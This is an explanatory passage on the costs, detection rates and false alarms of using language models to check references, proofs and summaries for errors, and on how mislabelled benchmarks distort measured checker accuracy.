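In reference checking, people's time costs far more than computing. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 references costs $5.00 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.55 with GPT-5.1, with a typical wait of about two seconds per reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lookups costs $13.25 per 1,000 references and takes nearly ten seconds for each. The rule-based tool costs a fraction of a cent per reference.

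Suppose a person needs two minutes to check each flag. For 10,000 references, Claude Opus 4.7 would cost $50 to run and its flags would take 56 hours to check. GPT-5.1 would cost about $16 to run, but its flags would take 140 hours to check, so it would be much more expensive once the checker's wages are included. For each false reference found, a person would spend about 19 minutes checking flags with Claude and 50 minutes with GPT-5.1.

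Whether 50 minutes is too much depends on how much harm a missed error would do. It may be reasonable for a court filing but not for a reading list. Kim and colleagues recommend a low false alarm rate when errors are rare and reviewers are few, and a high detection rate when a miss would be harmful or errors are common. An author checking a draft before submission may prefer a high detection rate, since nobody else sees the false alarms.

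Computing costs matter more when the material is long. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) checked a benchmark of mathematical proofs with a smaller open model instead of GPT-5.4, which would have cost about $4,800. The smaller model finished in under an hour on computers the researchers already had. In a comparison, the two models disagreed on 17 proofs, and GPT-5.4 was right about 13. The smaller model most often erred by accepting a proof that skipped an important step.

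Some checks take almost no extra time or computation. *COVE* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that a set of ordinary programs at the software company Infosys adds 0.26 milliseconds per answer and needs no further model calls. These programs check structure and consistency, so catching most factual errors still requires a source. Using the generator's own token probabilities also needs no further model calls, but they are a weaker signal than a second model's scores. On Mistral's maths solutions, at a false alarm rate of about 30 percent, the monitor caught over 90 percent of the wrong solutions with a second model and only about half with token probabilities.

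### When the benchmark's labels are wrong

Some apparent false alarms are correct flags on answers that a benchmark wrongly labels as correct. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, for unsupported content. When the models and the original human label did not all agree, two people re-examined the summary. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

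In SummEval, Gemini flagged 59 of the 100 summaries, contradicting the original labels, and the reviewers agreed with Gemini on 54. In QAGS-C, they agreed with 15 of 16 such flags. With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose by 4.3 points on QAGS-C and 2.3 on SummEval, and Gemini's rose by 8.5 and 3.8.

The method probably exaggerates these gains. The two reviewers were researchers on the study and saw the models' reasons before deciding, which can draw people towards a model's verdict. If they couldn't agree, they used the majority of five labels, two of which came from the models. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which both models had agreed with the original label, so any shared errors remained. The new SummEval scores also rest on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100.

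Label errors can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. An audit of HALLMARK found 27 real papers in the main comparison that the benchmark had labelled as false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. Under the old labels, these false alarms would all have counted as correct.

Wrong labels distort the results of good checkers most. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of correct answers. If 3 percent of the answers labelled correct are in fact wrong, its measured false alarm rate will be

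0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.90 = 4.6 percent,

more than twice the true rate. At 2 percent prevalence, a developer who trusted that measurement would expect 28 percent of the flags to be right, when the true figure is 48 percent. Re-examining a sample of the apparent false alarms, without showing reviewers the checker's reasons, would reveal much of this error before the developer rejects a good checker.
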